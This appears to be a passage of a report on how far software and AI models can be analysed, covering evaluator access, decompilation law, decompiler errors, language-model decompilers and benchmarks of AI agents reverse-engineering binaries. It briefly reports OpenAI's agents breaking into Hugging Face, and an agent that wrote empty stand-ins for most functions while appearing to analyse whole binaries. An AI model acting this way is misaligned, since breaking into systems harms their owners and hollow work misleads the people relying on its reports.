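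One of the four, Apollo Research, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also prevent it from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

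Even generous access is of limited use without enough time to analyse the material. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI for six days in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One researcher described the agents' work as often wrong or missing key details.

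Charnock and colleagues treat time as a part of access, separate from access to the model and information about it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but they found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. They propose three levels of access: black-box with minimal information, grey-box with substantial information, and white-box with comprehensive information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditors take on trust. At the highest level, auditors aim to rule out deception by the company as well as honest mistakes.

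### What analysts can do with systems they can already use

A person may have very different levels of access to three products on the same laptop. "Repeat" in the table means getting the same result again under the same conditions.

| System | Read | Run | Pause | Alter | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted language model | Outputs, sometimes probabilities | Within the provider's limits | No | Prompts and settings, sometimes fine-tuning | Unreliable, since the provider can replace the model |
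| Downloaded binary that works offline | Every byte | Yes | Between any two instructions | Any byte | Usually, with the same files, clock and random numbers |
| Open-weight model without its training data | Every weight and activation | Yes, with enough hardware | Between any two steps of the calculation | Any weight or activation | A single answer, with the same software and hardware; not the training |

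Many products combine different levels of access. A phone app may rely on a server for every important decision, so an analyst can read the entire downloaded binary and still learn little about those decisions. A maker can also pack or encrypt a binary, so that the bytes on disk differ from the instructions that will run.

If an open-weight model gives bad medical advice, an analyst can trace the calculation behind it as often as she likes. But without the training data, she can't remove a suspicious set of web pages and retrain the model to test whether they caused the bad advice. Even with the data, retraining a large model could be far too expensive.

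### What the law gives access to

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to general-purpose AI models through interfaces or other technical means, "including source code". The Commission can do this when the provider's documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It can fine providers that refuse.

The Act doesn't mention model weights here, and access to source code alone would leave the Commission with a serious gap. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) fills it by listing weights separately from source code, along with the hosting infrastructure and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees have, and the Commission can require a provider to switch off logging that would show what its evaluators are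 doing. Training data isn't named, but the list is open-ended. These rights belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so they don't help a customer or a journalist.

Private analysts of ordinary software mostly have to work within copyright law. The EU's Software Directive of 2009 lets lawful users observe, study and test a program while running it, and a contract cannot take that right away. Decompiling is more restricted: a lawful user may do it without permission if it is indispensable for making another program work with the first, and only for the parts needed. In 2021, in *Top System v Belgian State*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a lawful purchaser may also decompile a program to correct errors that affect how it works. The directive gives no general permission to decompile a program just to find out why it does something.

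American law relies more on the courts. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), an appeals court held that disassembling a program is fair use if there is no other way to reach its unprotected functional elements and the analyst has a legitimate reason. A licence can still forbid disassembly, and another appeals court enforced such a ban in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 also prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, with exceptions that include interoperability and some security research. An analyst with an encrypted binary on her own disk may therefore still need one of those exceptions to unlock it lawfully.

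## Recovering a readable program from machine code

An analyst who may lawfully open a binary still has to make it readable. A disassembler translates the machine code into a list of processor instructions. A decompiler produces code that resembles C. The best-known decompilers are Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency gives away, and Hex-Rays, a commercial product that works with the disassembler IDA Pro. Neither can restore the original source code, because much of it is no longer in the file.

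### What compilation removes

Here is part of a shop's program in C:

```
struct order_line {
    int product_id;
    int quantity;
    int unit_price;    /* in pence */
};

int line_total(struct order_line *line) {
    return line->quantity * line->unit_price;
}
```

The structure groups three whole numbers of four bytes each. The function receives the address of one such group and multiplies two of its fields. For a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor running Linux, an optimising compiler can turn the function into eight bytes, which make up three instructions:

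```
8B 47 04       mov   eax, [rdi+4]
0F AF 47 08    imul  eax, [rdi+8]
C3             ret
```

The names eax and rdi refer to registers, small storage slots inside the processor. When the function starts, rdi holds the address of the order line. The first instruction loads the number stored four bytes after that address into eax. The next multiplies it by the number stored eight bytes after the address, and the last returns to the caller with the result in eax. A decompiler produces something like this:

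```
int FUN_00101140(long param_1) {
    return *(int *)(param_1 + 4) * *(int *)(param_1 + 8);
}
```

The code is correct, but the comment about pence is missing and the reader has to guess what the two numbers are. A function that multiplies the width and height of an image could compile to the same eight bytes, and so could one that multiplies the second and third elements of an array. The instructions don't show whether the numbers can be negative, since this multiplication gives the same 32 bits either way. The function never reads the first four bytes of the structure, so a reader can't tell from it that they hold a product number.

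Other parts of the binary may supply clues. Text that the program displays has to stay in the file, so if a caller prints the result after "Total: £", the result is almost certainly a total in pounds. The names of functions in shared libraries usually stay too, because the operating system needs them to connect the program to the library. A compiler can also record the names of the program's own functions (symbols), but many developers remove them before release. Compilers also often replace calls to a short function with copies of its code (inlining), which leaves no boundary to show that the multiplication was a separate function.

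Compilation preserves a program's behaviour. The compiler may reorder, merge or delete steps, but the result must be one that the language allows. An analyst can also learn from the machine code, but not from the source, what the program does in cases that the C standard leaves undefined. For example, an order for 50,000 items at £500 each comes to 2.5 billion pence, which is too large for a four-byte signed number. The multiplication instruction keeps the lowest 32 bits, so this binary returns about −1.8 billion pence, or −£17.9 million.

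### From bytes to instructions

A disassembler must first identify which bytes are instructions. The file marks one region as code, but that region can also contain tables, constants and padding. Instructions on these processors are between 1 and 15 bytes long, and nothing marks where each one begins. If a disassembler starts reading line_total one byte late, the remaining seven bytes decode as three valid instructions that add 15 to a register, compare a register with a number in memory, and combine two other registers. The multiplication and the return are missing from the listing, and the disassembler reports no error.

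Disassemblers use two main strategies. Linear sweep decodes a whole region from beginning to end, so it finds nearly all the code but also misreads any data in between as instructions. Recursive descent starts at the program's entry point and follows its jumps and calls. Nearly everything it finds is real code, but it misses any code it can't reach this way.

A review by Pang, Yu and colleagues (2020) compared open-source and commercial tools on 3,788 binaries. The linear-sweep tool objdump found at least 99.9% of the instructions on average, but on OpenSSL, an encryption library which has a lot of data mixed in with its code, about 15% of what it listed as instructions were not instructions. Recursive descent alone missed 49% of the code on average.

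Practical tools therefore add rules of thumb, such as searching the gaps for byte patterns that functions usually begin with. This rule recovered roughly another 32% of the code. With such rules, IDA Pro found between 93% and 99.99% of instructions on average, depending on the compiler and its settings. But the rules don't guarantee correct results. For example, data can contain one of these patterns by chance.

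The tools in that comparison are now at least six years old, but the problem remains. *Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (2025) describes a way to check a disassembler without the source code, designed to report only real errors. In tests, it found many significant disassembly errors.

### Why indirect jumps are hard

Most jumps contain their destination, so a disassembler can follow them, but an indirect jump goes to an address that the program calculates while it runs. Compilers often produce one when the source code chooses between many cases. If the shop has eight delivery zones, each with its own rule for postage, the compiler may store the addresses of the eight rules in a table. The program checks that the zone number is no higher than seven, looks up the address at that position, and jumps to it.

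To follow this jump, the disassembler has to find the table and work out how many entries it has. If it reads only six, it may miss the code for two zones. If it reads ten, it treats two unrelated numbers as addresses and may decode data as code. The number of entries usually depends on the check before the jump, but the compiler may have placed that check some distance away or written it in an unusual form. The tools that Pang and colleagues studied trace the value back only a limited distance, and several discard any table above a set size.

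A tool needs a program's control flow (the possible routes through it) to know which bytes are code, but it has to analyse the code to work out where an indirect jump leads. No algorithm can work this out correctly for every program. Calls can be indirect too, for instance when a program stores the address of a function to run after a download finishes. Few recent papers that apply machine learning to compiled programs focus on such calls. *SoK: AI-Augmented Binary Reversing* (2026) sorted 246 papers by their main task and found 41 about detecting malware and one about finding the targets of indirect calls.

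Control-flow recovery also goes wrong at function boundaries. Some functions never return, such as one that prints an error and ends the program. The bytes after a call to such a function may be data or the start of another function, but a tool that doesn't detect that the call never returns will decode them as the next instructions to run. This mistake caused about 65% of the false instructions in Ghidra's output in the 2020 comparison. Compilers also replace a call at the end of a function with a plain jump, which saves a step when the program runs but makes two functions look like one.

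### From instructions to C-like code

Next, the decompiler has to turn registers and memory locations into variables with types. Compilers reuse registers, so eax may hold a price in one line and a customer's age in the next, and the decompiler has to separate them into two variables. The number 4,210,704 looks the same in the file whether it is a population or the address of a table, so the decompiler infers types from how the program uses each value. If the program passes a number to a function that measures the length of text, the number is probably the address of some text. When there is little evidence, the decompiler may present a structure as an array, or as a bare address with offsets, as happened with line_total.

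The decompiler then has to arrange the jumps into loops and conditions. Machine code has no "while" or "else", and after optimisation the original loop may no longer be recognisable. *AutoDecompiler* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that fills a list of n numbers with n, n + 2, n + 4 and so on. The source code uses a counter that goes up by one each time. IDA Pro's decompiled version instead keeps the next value to write, adds 2 to it each time, and stops when it reaches 3n. For n = 3 it correctly writes 3, 5 and 7 and stops at 9, but most readers will need a moment to see why this works. When a decompiler can't fit the jumps into loops and conditions, it uses "goto" statements, which send the reader back and forth through the listing.

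Naming is the last step, and traditional decompilers barely attempt it. They number the variables or name them after their location, as in iVar1 and local_48. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (Archibald and Thijssen, 2026) shows the same short function twice, once with names such as "max" and once with names such as param_1. The logic is identical, but most programmers would see at a glance that the first version finds the largest number in a list, and would have to work through the second line by line.

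### Why Java and .NET are easier

Java compilers don't normally produce instructions for a physical processor. They produce bytecode, instructions for a program called the Java Virtual Machine, which runs them or translates them into machine code. If the order line were a Java class, the method that calculates its total would compile to something like this:

```
aload_0
getfield  OrderLine.quantity : int
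aload_0
getfield  OrderLine.unitPrice : int
imul
ireturn
```

A compiled Java file keeps the names and types of the fields, because the virtual machine uses them to find each field when it runs the program. The other early problems mostly disappear too. The file stores each method separately, so a decompiler doesn't have to search for where it begins. An instruction that chooses between many cases lists all its possible destinations, and a method can't jump into the middle of another one. The bytecode also stays close to the source, because the standard Java compiler leaves most optimisation to the virtual machine. Microsoft's .NET works in much the same way, and its files describe every type and method. Developers who want to make their programs harder to read can replace the names with meaningless ones, such as a, b and c, before release.

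Decompiled Java still contains errors. *Java Decompiler Diversity and its Application to Meta-decompilation* (Harrand, Soto-Valero and colleagues, 2020) tested eight decompilers on 2,041 classes from 14 projects. The best decompiler's output recompiled for 84% of classes and also passed the project's tests for 78%. The researchers call output that recompiles but behaves differently from the original "deceptive decompilation", because it can mislead a reader who trusts it. These figures are for whole classes, where one bad method can cause a failure, so they can't be compared directly with scores for single C functions.

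Compiling Java also loses some information. In one of their examples, the source builds an error message from a constant called RADIX. The compiler replaces the constant with its value, so the decompiled message contains only the number 16. A reader can no longer tell that this number and the one used in the calculation came from the same definition. This is a much smaller loss than in line_total, which lost every name and most of the type information.

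### How to score a decompiler

The easiest test is whether the output recompiles, but a version of line_total that always returns 0 would pass. A stricter test runs the recompiled function on sample inputs and compares the results with the original's. This would catch the version that returns 0, but if the only sample is two items at 2 pence each, a version that adds the quantity and price instead of multiplying them would still pass, because both give 4.

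Equivalence is stricter still, as it requires the same behaviour on every input. No method can decide this for all programs. One useful check is to recompile the output with the original compiler and settings, then compare the result with the original machine code byte by byte. A match is strong evidence that the function behaves the same way, but a mismatch proves little, because different sequences of instructions can do the same thing.

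Readability has no standard measure. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, October 2026), a review of language models that recover source code, found 53 metrics, 12 of them for readability, in 22 papers. Some papers count "goto" statements or nested conditions, some use ratings from a language model, and a few use ratings from people. The studies with people differ in their participants, questions and rating scales, so their results are hard to combine.

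Optimising for one of these measures can damage another. Archibald and Thijssen had an AI agent revise decompiled code so that, once recompiled, its control flow would look more like the original's. The similarity rose from between 0.5 and 0.7 to between 0.85 and 0.95 within a few rounds, but the code became harder to read. In one function, the agent replaced the sensible variable name "result" with "rax", the name of a register. They then designed a combined score:

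readability score = gate × (0.34 × familiarity + 0.33 × simplicity + 0.33 × idiom)

Familiarity measures how predictable the code is to a small language model. Simplicity covers branching, nesting and length, and idiom covers names, types and the absence of decompiler leftovers. The gate is 1 if the code's similarity to the original is at least 0.85 and 0.1 otherwise, so an agent gains little from readable code that no longer resembles the original.

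These checks don't guarantee that a reader will learn what the program is for. The decompiler's version of line_total, with its two offsets, should recompile to the original eight bytes and pass every test. A version that calls the numbers "width" and "height" would do the same and also score well for readability, even though those names misrepresent what the function does. Only a comparison with the original source would reveal the mistake, and analysts who use a decompiler usually don't have the source.

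### Language models as decompilers

A language model can suggest information that is missing from the binary, because its training data contains many programs. If a function multiplies two numbers and its caller prints the result after a pound sign, the model may well suggest naming the numbers "quantity" and "price", inferring these names from what programmers usually write. Some systems give the model the disassembly and ask for C, while others give it a traditional decompiler's output to improve.

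The models are better at producing code that compiles than code that behaves correctly. *HELIOS* (Achamyeleh, Thomare and Al Faruque, 2026) added a description of the function's control flow to the prompt. With Gemini 2.0, an older model, the share of outputs that compiled rose from 45% to 85%. Sending compiler errors back to the model raised it above 94%, but the share that passed the tests increased by at most 5.6 percentage points over the plain prompt.

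The function that fills a list shows how a plausible reconstruction can be wrong. Working from IDA Pro's output, a language model restored the counter and produced a more readable loop. But it got the formula slightly wrong, so for n = 3 the function returned 3, 7 and 9 instead of 3, 5 and 7. Liu, Sun and colleagues trained their AutoDecompiler models to revise code using compiler errors and failed tests. The model can try up to three times, and in this case it corrected the formula on the second attempt.

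However, a decompiled function can pass all the available tests and still behave differently from the original. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) generated new inputs with a fuzzer, a program that searches for inputs that exercise different parts of the code. They ran the original and decompiled functions on these inputs and compared the results. Of 12,133 decompiled functions that had passed every test supplied with the benchmarks, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on at least one new input.

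One of these functions, decode6, converts a position in a sequence into coordinates on a grid divided into bands six columns wide, with a narrower last band. The ten supplied tests use only small numbers that never reach the last band. Two language-model decompilers passed all ten tests but agreed with the original on only 70 and 66 of 100 new inputs, while the raw output of Ghidra and Hex-Rays was correct on all 100. For position 100 on a grid 16 wide and 8 high, the correct answer is column 12, row 6. One of the models' versions gave column 8, row −2, because it had merged the fixed width of six with the variable width of the last band.

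The same researchers tested 291 functions from real projects on GitHub. LLM4Decompile, a model that rewrites Ghidra's output, raised the share of functions that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that matched the original on every input fell from 74% to 62%. Nearly all of Ghidra's versions that compiled were correct, compared with just over two thirds of the model's. Ghidra's failures are less harmful to someone who wants to know what a program does, because a version that doesn't compile at least shows where the problem is.

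They traced much of the difference to invented details. When a traditional decompiler can't identify a field, it leaves a placeholder, such as an address plus 40. To write ordinary C, a model has to replace this with a named field in a structure, though the binary contains neither the name nor the structure. On the GitHub functions, 53% of the compiled outputs that contained an invented field, type or function call behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without one. Models probably invent more details and make more errors of other kinds on harder functions, so the inventions may not explain the whole gap. A more cautious system that edited Ghidra's text in place compiled slightly less often than Ghidra, but 69% of its outputs still matched the original.

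For 25 of 287 functions with publicly known vulnerabilities, LLM4Decompile produced code that compiled but didn't crash on the input that crashes the original. A security analyst who looked for the flaw in that code could wrongly conclude that the original function didn't have it.

Kohli and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, testing eight language-model methods on 45,000 samples. The samples came from 500 C functions, each compiled for nine kinds of processor at five levels of optimisation, with and without symbols. The best method was Agent4Decompile, which repairs a traditional decompiler's output in several rounds. In 64% of cases, its code recompiled and had parameters that the rest of the program could use. In 58% the code also passed the tests, and in 22% it recompiled to the same bytes as the original. The next best method passed the tests in 35% of cases.

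| System and test | Recompiled | Behaved correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 from disassembly, short exercises (Liu, Sun and colleagues) | 85% | 58% |
| AutoDecompiler 30B from IDA Pro's output, short exercises (Liu, Sun and colleagues) | 92% | 83% |
| Ghidra alone, GitHub functions (Liu, Raff and Micinski) | 75% | 74% |
| LLM4Decompile from Ghidra's output, GitHub functions (Liu, Raff and Micinski) | 90% | 62% |
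| Agent4Decompile, nine kinds of processor (Kohli and colleagues) | 64% | 58% |

These figures come from different programs and different definitions of success, so only rows from the same paper are comparable. The test set-up can also change a result greatly. On HumanEval, a set of short exercises, Ghidra's output passed the tests 14% of the time in Liu, Sun and colleagues' experiments and 81% of the time in Liu, Raff and Micinski's. For the AutoDecompiler models that work from disassembly, the developers reported between 73% and 88%, depending on the model's size, but the figure was 1% in the outside test. Differences in the code around the decompiled function, or in the feedback the model receives, may explain these gaps. Their size is a good reason not to rely on any single percentage.

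The review's figures may overstate or understate what current models can do. The functions come from a public collection that the models may have seen in training, which would raise the scores. But Agent4Decompile used an open model with 31 billion parameters, and its experiments suggest that larger models do better. A leading commercial model could plausibly beat 58%, though the behaviour of its output would still need to be checked.

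Results are much worse for programs written in languages other than C. In a smaller test with 50 functions per language, a model given one chance to fix compiler errors recovered working C from 59% of binaries compiled from C. When asked for code in the original language, it succeeded with 12% of C++ functions and 1% of Rust functions. Most of the C++ and Rust output compiled, but the test program couldn't call it because the parameters were wrong. Asking for C instead raised the success rates to 27% for C++ and 10% for Rust. Traditional decompilers also produce C-like code whatever the original language, so the model starts from code that represents Rust poorly.

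All of these scores are for one function at a time, but a real binary may contain thousands that depend on each other. In their first experiment, Archibald and Thijssen gave an agent control of Ghidra and let it work through whole binaries. When a binary had hundreds of functions, the agent really analysed only 10% to 15% of them and wrote empty stand-ins for many of the others. It also misremembered the parameters of functions it had already renamed, so its names and types were inconsistent across the program.

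## What it costs to understand a binary

After a decompiler produces C-like code, somebody still has to read it, pick out the functions that matter and work out what they are for. Until recently only people did this work, and only a few studies have timed them, mostly on small programs. In 2026 researchers also began to time AI agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps with tools such as a decompiler.

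### How human analysts work

Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) studied 16 reverse engineers, people who analyse programs without the source code, in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*. They asked each participant to open a program they had recently worked on and repeat the analysis on a video call. The calls lasted 70 minutes on average, while the original projects had taken from several hours to weeks.

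The researchers divide the work into three phases. The analyst starts with an overview of what the program does. For the first lender's binary, she might list the text it contains and the library functions it calls. Next, she skims the functions most likely to matter, perhaps those that use the words "application refused", and forms hypotheses, for example that a comparison with 0.4 checks the applicant's debts against their income. Then she tests them, often by running the program in a debugger. Each answer raises new questions, so analysts alternate between skimming and testing until they have the information they need.

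Analysts therefore don't read most functions closely. They also save time by recognising what the researchers call beacons, patterns that suggest what code does before they read it line by line. For instance, a request for a secure random number together with several bit shifts suggests encryption. An analyst who doesn't know the pattern has to work through the arithmetic. The interviews can't show how much time beacons save, because each analyst worked on a different program.

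In *RE-mind* (2022), a study by Alessandro Mantovani and colleagues, 39 novices and 33 experts all analysed the same two unknown binaries. They spent a total of 16,325 minutes on the disassembly, or nearly four hours per person. The researchers recorded their activity with a web-based disassembler they had built themselves. According to *reAnalyst* (2024), this kind of logging doesn't work with other companies' tools. Keystrokes and screenshots can be recorded with any tool, but interpreting them by hand takes too long for a large experiment.

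In an experiment that Votipka and colleagues cite, people needed 39 minutes on average to answer common malware-analysis questions about decompiled snippets of fewer than 150 lines.

Projects to recover a whole program are at the other extreme. The Zelda Reverse Engineering Team spent almost two years rewriting a version of the 1998 game *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* as C code that compiles to the same bytes as the original, finishing in November 2021. The team members were volunteers and their number varied, so the two years can't be converted into hours. Burk, Pagani and colleagues (2022) call this kind of result "perfect decompilation" in *Decomperson*, and collected snapshots of over 300 successful attempts by people.

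Perfect decompilation is a different goal from the one most analysts have. A volunteer can write source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original function and still have to call it func_80012345, because nobody knows yet what it is for. A malware analyst may finish the job after examining only a tenth of the program.

### Understanding per minute

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help human analysts. They recruited 24 novices and 24 experts, classified by self-reported experience. Each participant analysed two small programs in IDA Pro without running them, with a language model's help on one program chosen at random. Participants then explained in writing how each program worked, and the researchers marked each explanation against a list of seven points. The sessions totalled more than 109 hours, or about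 70 minutes per person per program.

To combine speed with understanding, the researchers used a simple ratio:

understanding rate = understanding score ÷ time taken

Someone who gets six points in an hour has a rate of 0.10 points per minute. Someone who gets three points in 20 minutes has a rate of 0.15 and ranks higher, despite missing more than half of what there was to find. That ranking might be right for triage, where an analyst wants a quick idea of each of a hundred suspicious files, but it is wrong for someone who has to find every server that a piece of malware contacts. The measure does track skill to some degree, since the self-described experts had significantly higher rates than the novices.

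With a language model's help, the novices' rate rose by about 98% to match the experts' rate, which hardly changed. The models were most useful for functions that implement a well-known algorithm, which people identified up to 2.4 times faster. They were less useful for finding vulnerabilities, where invented details misled some of the experts. With a model, people recovered at least 66% more names, types and comments, but most of what the models contributed was unhelpful.

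The experiment took place in 2024 and 2025, so these models are well behind current ones. The researchers also recruited most of the participants through personal and professional contacts. Still, a tool that doubles one group's speed and doesn't help another illustrates why an estimate of the effort needed to understand a binary has to include a description of the analyst.

### Agents on the same two programs

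In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) had AI agents analyse the same two programs without human help. One program, RPC, answers messages in a custom format that combines text encoding, compression and encryption. It also generates passwords from the time, which makes them guessable. The other, Secrets, is an encrypted file manager with a flaw that exposes the administrator's files. To earn full marks, an analyst has to understand both how the programs normally work and what their weaknesses are.

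The researchers tested nine models five times each on every program. The agents controlled IDA Pro through 61 tools and, like the human participants, could not run the programs. For each program, the researchers compared the agents with the ten people, out of 48, who had the highest understanding rates. They compared only the scores, which were out of seven.

| Analyst | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
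| Ten best humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 humans | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten lowest humans | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored about as high as the ten best people. With so few runs, the averages alone are weak evidence, so the researchers tested whether each model could be more than one point worse, and they ruled this out for all three models on both programs. The three models took about 11 minutes per program on average, while the ten best people took 75 minutes for RPC and 47 for Secrets. The ranking favours fast people, so the time gap between the models and a typical participant would be even larger.

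The other six models did much worse. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model made at most two useful tool calls before submitting a complete write-up of the program.

When the researchers replaced the decompiled code with the original source, the average score of all nine models rose by only 0.80 points on RPC and 0.58 on Secrets. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers class as frontier models, showed no statistically significant gain as a group. The benefit is surprisingly small, given that the original source restores every name, type and comment that compilation removes. One reason is that the best models already scored close to full marks on RPC.

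But the strongest agents had less work to do when they had the source code. The share of functions they looked at fell from 89% to 65% on RPC and from 73% to 33% on Secrets, while their scores stayed about the same. If analysability is a matter of effort, the source made these programs easier to analyse.

Putting the entire decompiled program into the prompt, so that the models no longer had to fetch functions one at a time, helped the weaker models far more. It raised the nine-model average by 2.09 points on RPC and 0.84 on Secrets. Gemma 4, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, went from 3.2 points to 6.8 on RPC. Evidently it could analyse the code but not navigate it with the tools.

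Strong agents also read differently from people. On RPC, a typical top human returned to functions they had already seen in about 86% of views, compared with 8% for a typical strong agent. The human mostly moved between functions that call each other, while the agent jumped to unconnected code in 82% of its moves. People renamed functions and left comments. The strong agents had tools for this but never used them, presumably because everything they had read was still in their context window, the text a model can take into account at once.

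This works only if the program fits in the context window. Doria and colleagues decompiled 4,000 real binaries and found that the code exceeded a window of a million tokens (word fragments) for 2% of Linux system binaries and 39% of Windows applications. The disassembly is about twice as long as the decompiled code.

The experiment is too limited to show that agents now match professionals in general. It used two small programs and excluded debuggers, which the analysts Votipka studied relied on to test their hypotheses. For each program, it compared the agents with ten people chosen for their performance, some of whom may have had a language model's help on that program. Another language model marked the write-ups, although it agreed with human markers on 94.5% of a sample. The programs and their source code were online before some of the models finished training, so those models may have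 recognised them.

### Large programs that no model has seen

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) presents SRE-Bench, a benchmark of 262 binaries intended to avoid both small programs and familiar ones. Experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch and have kept them private. The programs average about 16,900 lines of C, C++, Rust or Go. The researchers compiled them with various settings, with and without protection against analysis, to produce the binaries.

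The programs fall into five groups, and each binary comes with six tasks that can be graded automatically. For a file compressor, the agent must write a decoder that restores six archives exactly. For a harmless imitation of malware, it must write a clean-up tool that undoes everything the malware did and leaves the user's files alone. The other groups are network protocols, games with hidden behaviours, and the built-in software of an invented microcontroller. Unlike the agents in the two-program experiment, these agents can run the binaries and use a debugger.

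In the public runs, the models had their normal safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and each run could last up to 500 steps or six hours.

| Model | Binaries graded, of 262 | Mean score, of 6 | Fully solved | Cost per binary | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 5.55 | 149 | $13.50 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 3.69 | 80 | $42.50 | 88 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 2.58 | 60 | $34.70 | 123 |
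| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 1.91 | 32 | $23.60 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 1.02 | 10 | $17.80 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 262 | 0.85 | 2 | $0.50 | 61 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 0.45 | 2 | $13.50 | 66 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0.21 | 0 | $26.60 | 149 |

Claude Opus 5 fully solved one binary in eight here, whereas the older Opus 4.8 kept up with the best humans on two small programs. Some of the difference comes from the protection on about half of the binaries here. At least between models, higher spending did not lead to better understanding. GPT-6 Astra scored highest and cost about a third as much per binary as GPT-5.6 Sol.

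Astra's score needs correcting, though, because it refused so many tasks on safety grounds that only 181 of the 262 binaries were graded, none of them games or microcontroller software. It fully solved 149, which is 82% of the graded binaries but 57% of the total. Leaving out games also raised its average, because they were its weakest group once it was allowed to attempt them.

A separate set of runs took place inside OpenAI and Anthropic, without safeguards or budget limits. The models had four attempts at each binary. Astra fully solved a binary in 88.0% of attempts, and it solved 99.2% of binaries at least once. The corresponding figures were 82.1% and 98.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 55.8% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The five models' 16,768 attempts cost roughly $566,000 in total at estimated prices, or about $34 each. Outsiders can't repeat these runs, and several of the researchers work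 for the companies whose models they tested.

The 99.2% figure is easy to misread because it depends on the benchmark's private grader to identify the correct attempts. For 69 of the 262 binaries, some of Astra's four attempts were right and others were wrong. An analyst with a real binary has no such grader and would still have to find out which of four plausible reports to believe.

How hard that is depends on the task. She can check a decoder for the file compressor by compressing some of her own files and seeing whether the decoder restores them. A clean-up tool for malware is harder to check because she would need to know everything the malware changed, which is what she asked the agent to find out. The researchers didn't test whether a model can pick out its own correct attempt.

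The wording of a task also affected success rates. Adding one sentence about how the grader judges malware clean-up raised Opus 5.5's success rate from 76.3% to 82.1%. The agent may have better understood what the researchers wanted without understanding the binary any better.

Results on three compressors show how much work prior knowledge can save. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 the same kind of task on eight unprotected builds of each compressor.

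| Program | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small and private, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 solved, $0.90, 5 minutes | 8 of 8 solved, $1.60, 7 minutes |
| Public compressor with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8 solved, $2.19, 10 minutes | 8 of 8 solved, $2.78, 11 minutes |
| Large and private | 7 of 8 solved, $31.45, 95 minutes | 3 of 8 solved, $24.37, 97 minutes |

The models reverse-engineered the small program at almost no cost, even though it was new to them. The altered public program, which was real, widely used software, took only a few minutes longer. Only the large private program was expensive. Spence and colleagues conclude that a benchmark has to be both large and unfamiliar to measure reverse engineering. This seems right, but they tested only one program of each kind, so some of the difference could come from the algorithms rather than the size, since the large compressor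 combines six modified compression methods with its own error correction.

The same comparison suggests that an average cost per line may be misleading for real software. Most commercial programs contain a lot of open-source code, and an agent may get through that code from memory but slow down sharply when it reaches the company's own.

Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, found more direct evidence of memorisation. They tested nine models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles from two collections of public competition problems, in which the solver has to extract a secret string. For one collection, models could sometimes give the string after reading only the puzzle's description. When the researchers renamed or reworded the puzzles, the models still solved most of those they had solved before, so they were also doing real analysis.

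On the hard puzzles, the agents usually managed to disassemble the program and map its structure, but couldn't work out what the code meant. Benkraouda and colleagues report that larger budgets and more reasoning fixed few of these failures, which they attribute to a lack of competence. In SRE-Bench, however, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 5.8% at its medium reasoning setting to 55.8% at its maximum, where it wrote about eight times as much text per attempt. The two experiments used different tasks and tools, and what limits performance may well differ between models. A failed analysis on a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a binary is hard to understand.

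### Making a program harder to analyse

Most software companies don't want to make their programs easy to analyse, and malware authors want to even less. Obfuscation makes a program harder to understand without changing how it behaves. In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Christian Collberg and his colleagues proposed four criteria for judging such a change. Potency is how much harder the program becomes for a person to understand. Resilience is how hard the change is to undo automatically, including the work of writing a tool to do it. Cost is how much the change adds to the program's running time and size. Stealth is how well the new code blends in with the rest.

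Replacing every name in a Java program with a meaningless one is potent and adds no run-time overhead. It is also resilient in an unusual way, because the file no longer contains the original names, so no tool can recover them and an analyst can only guess new ones.

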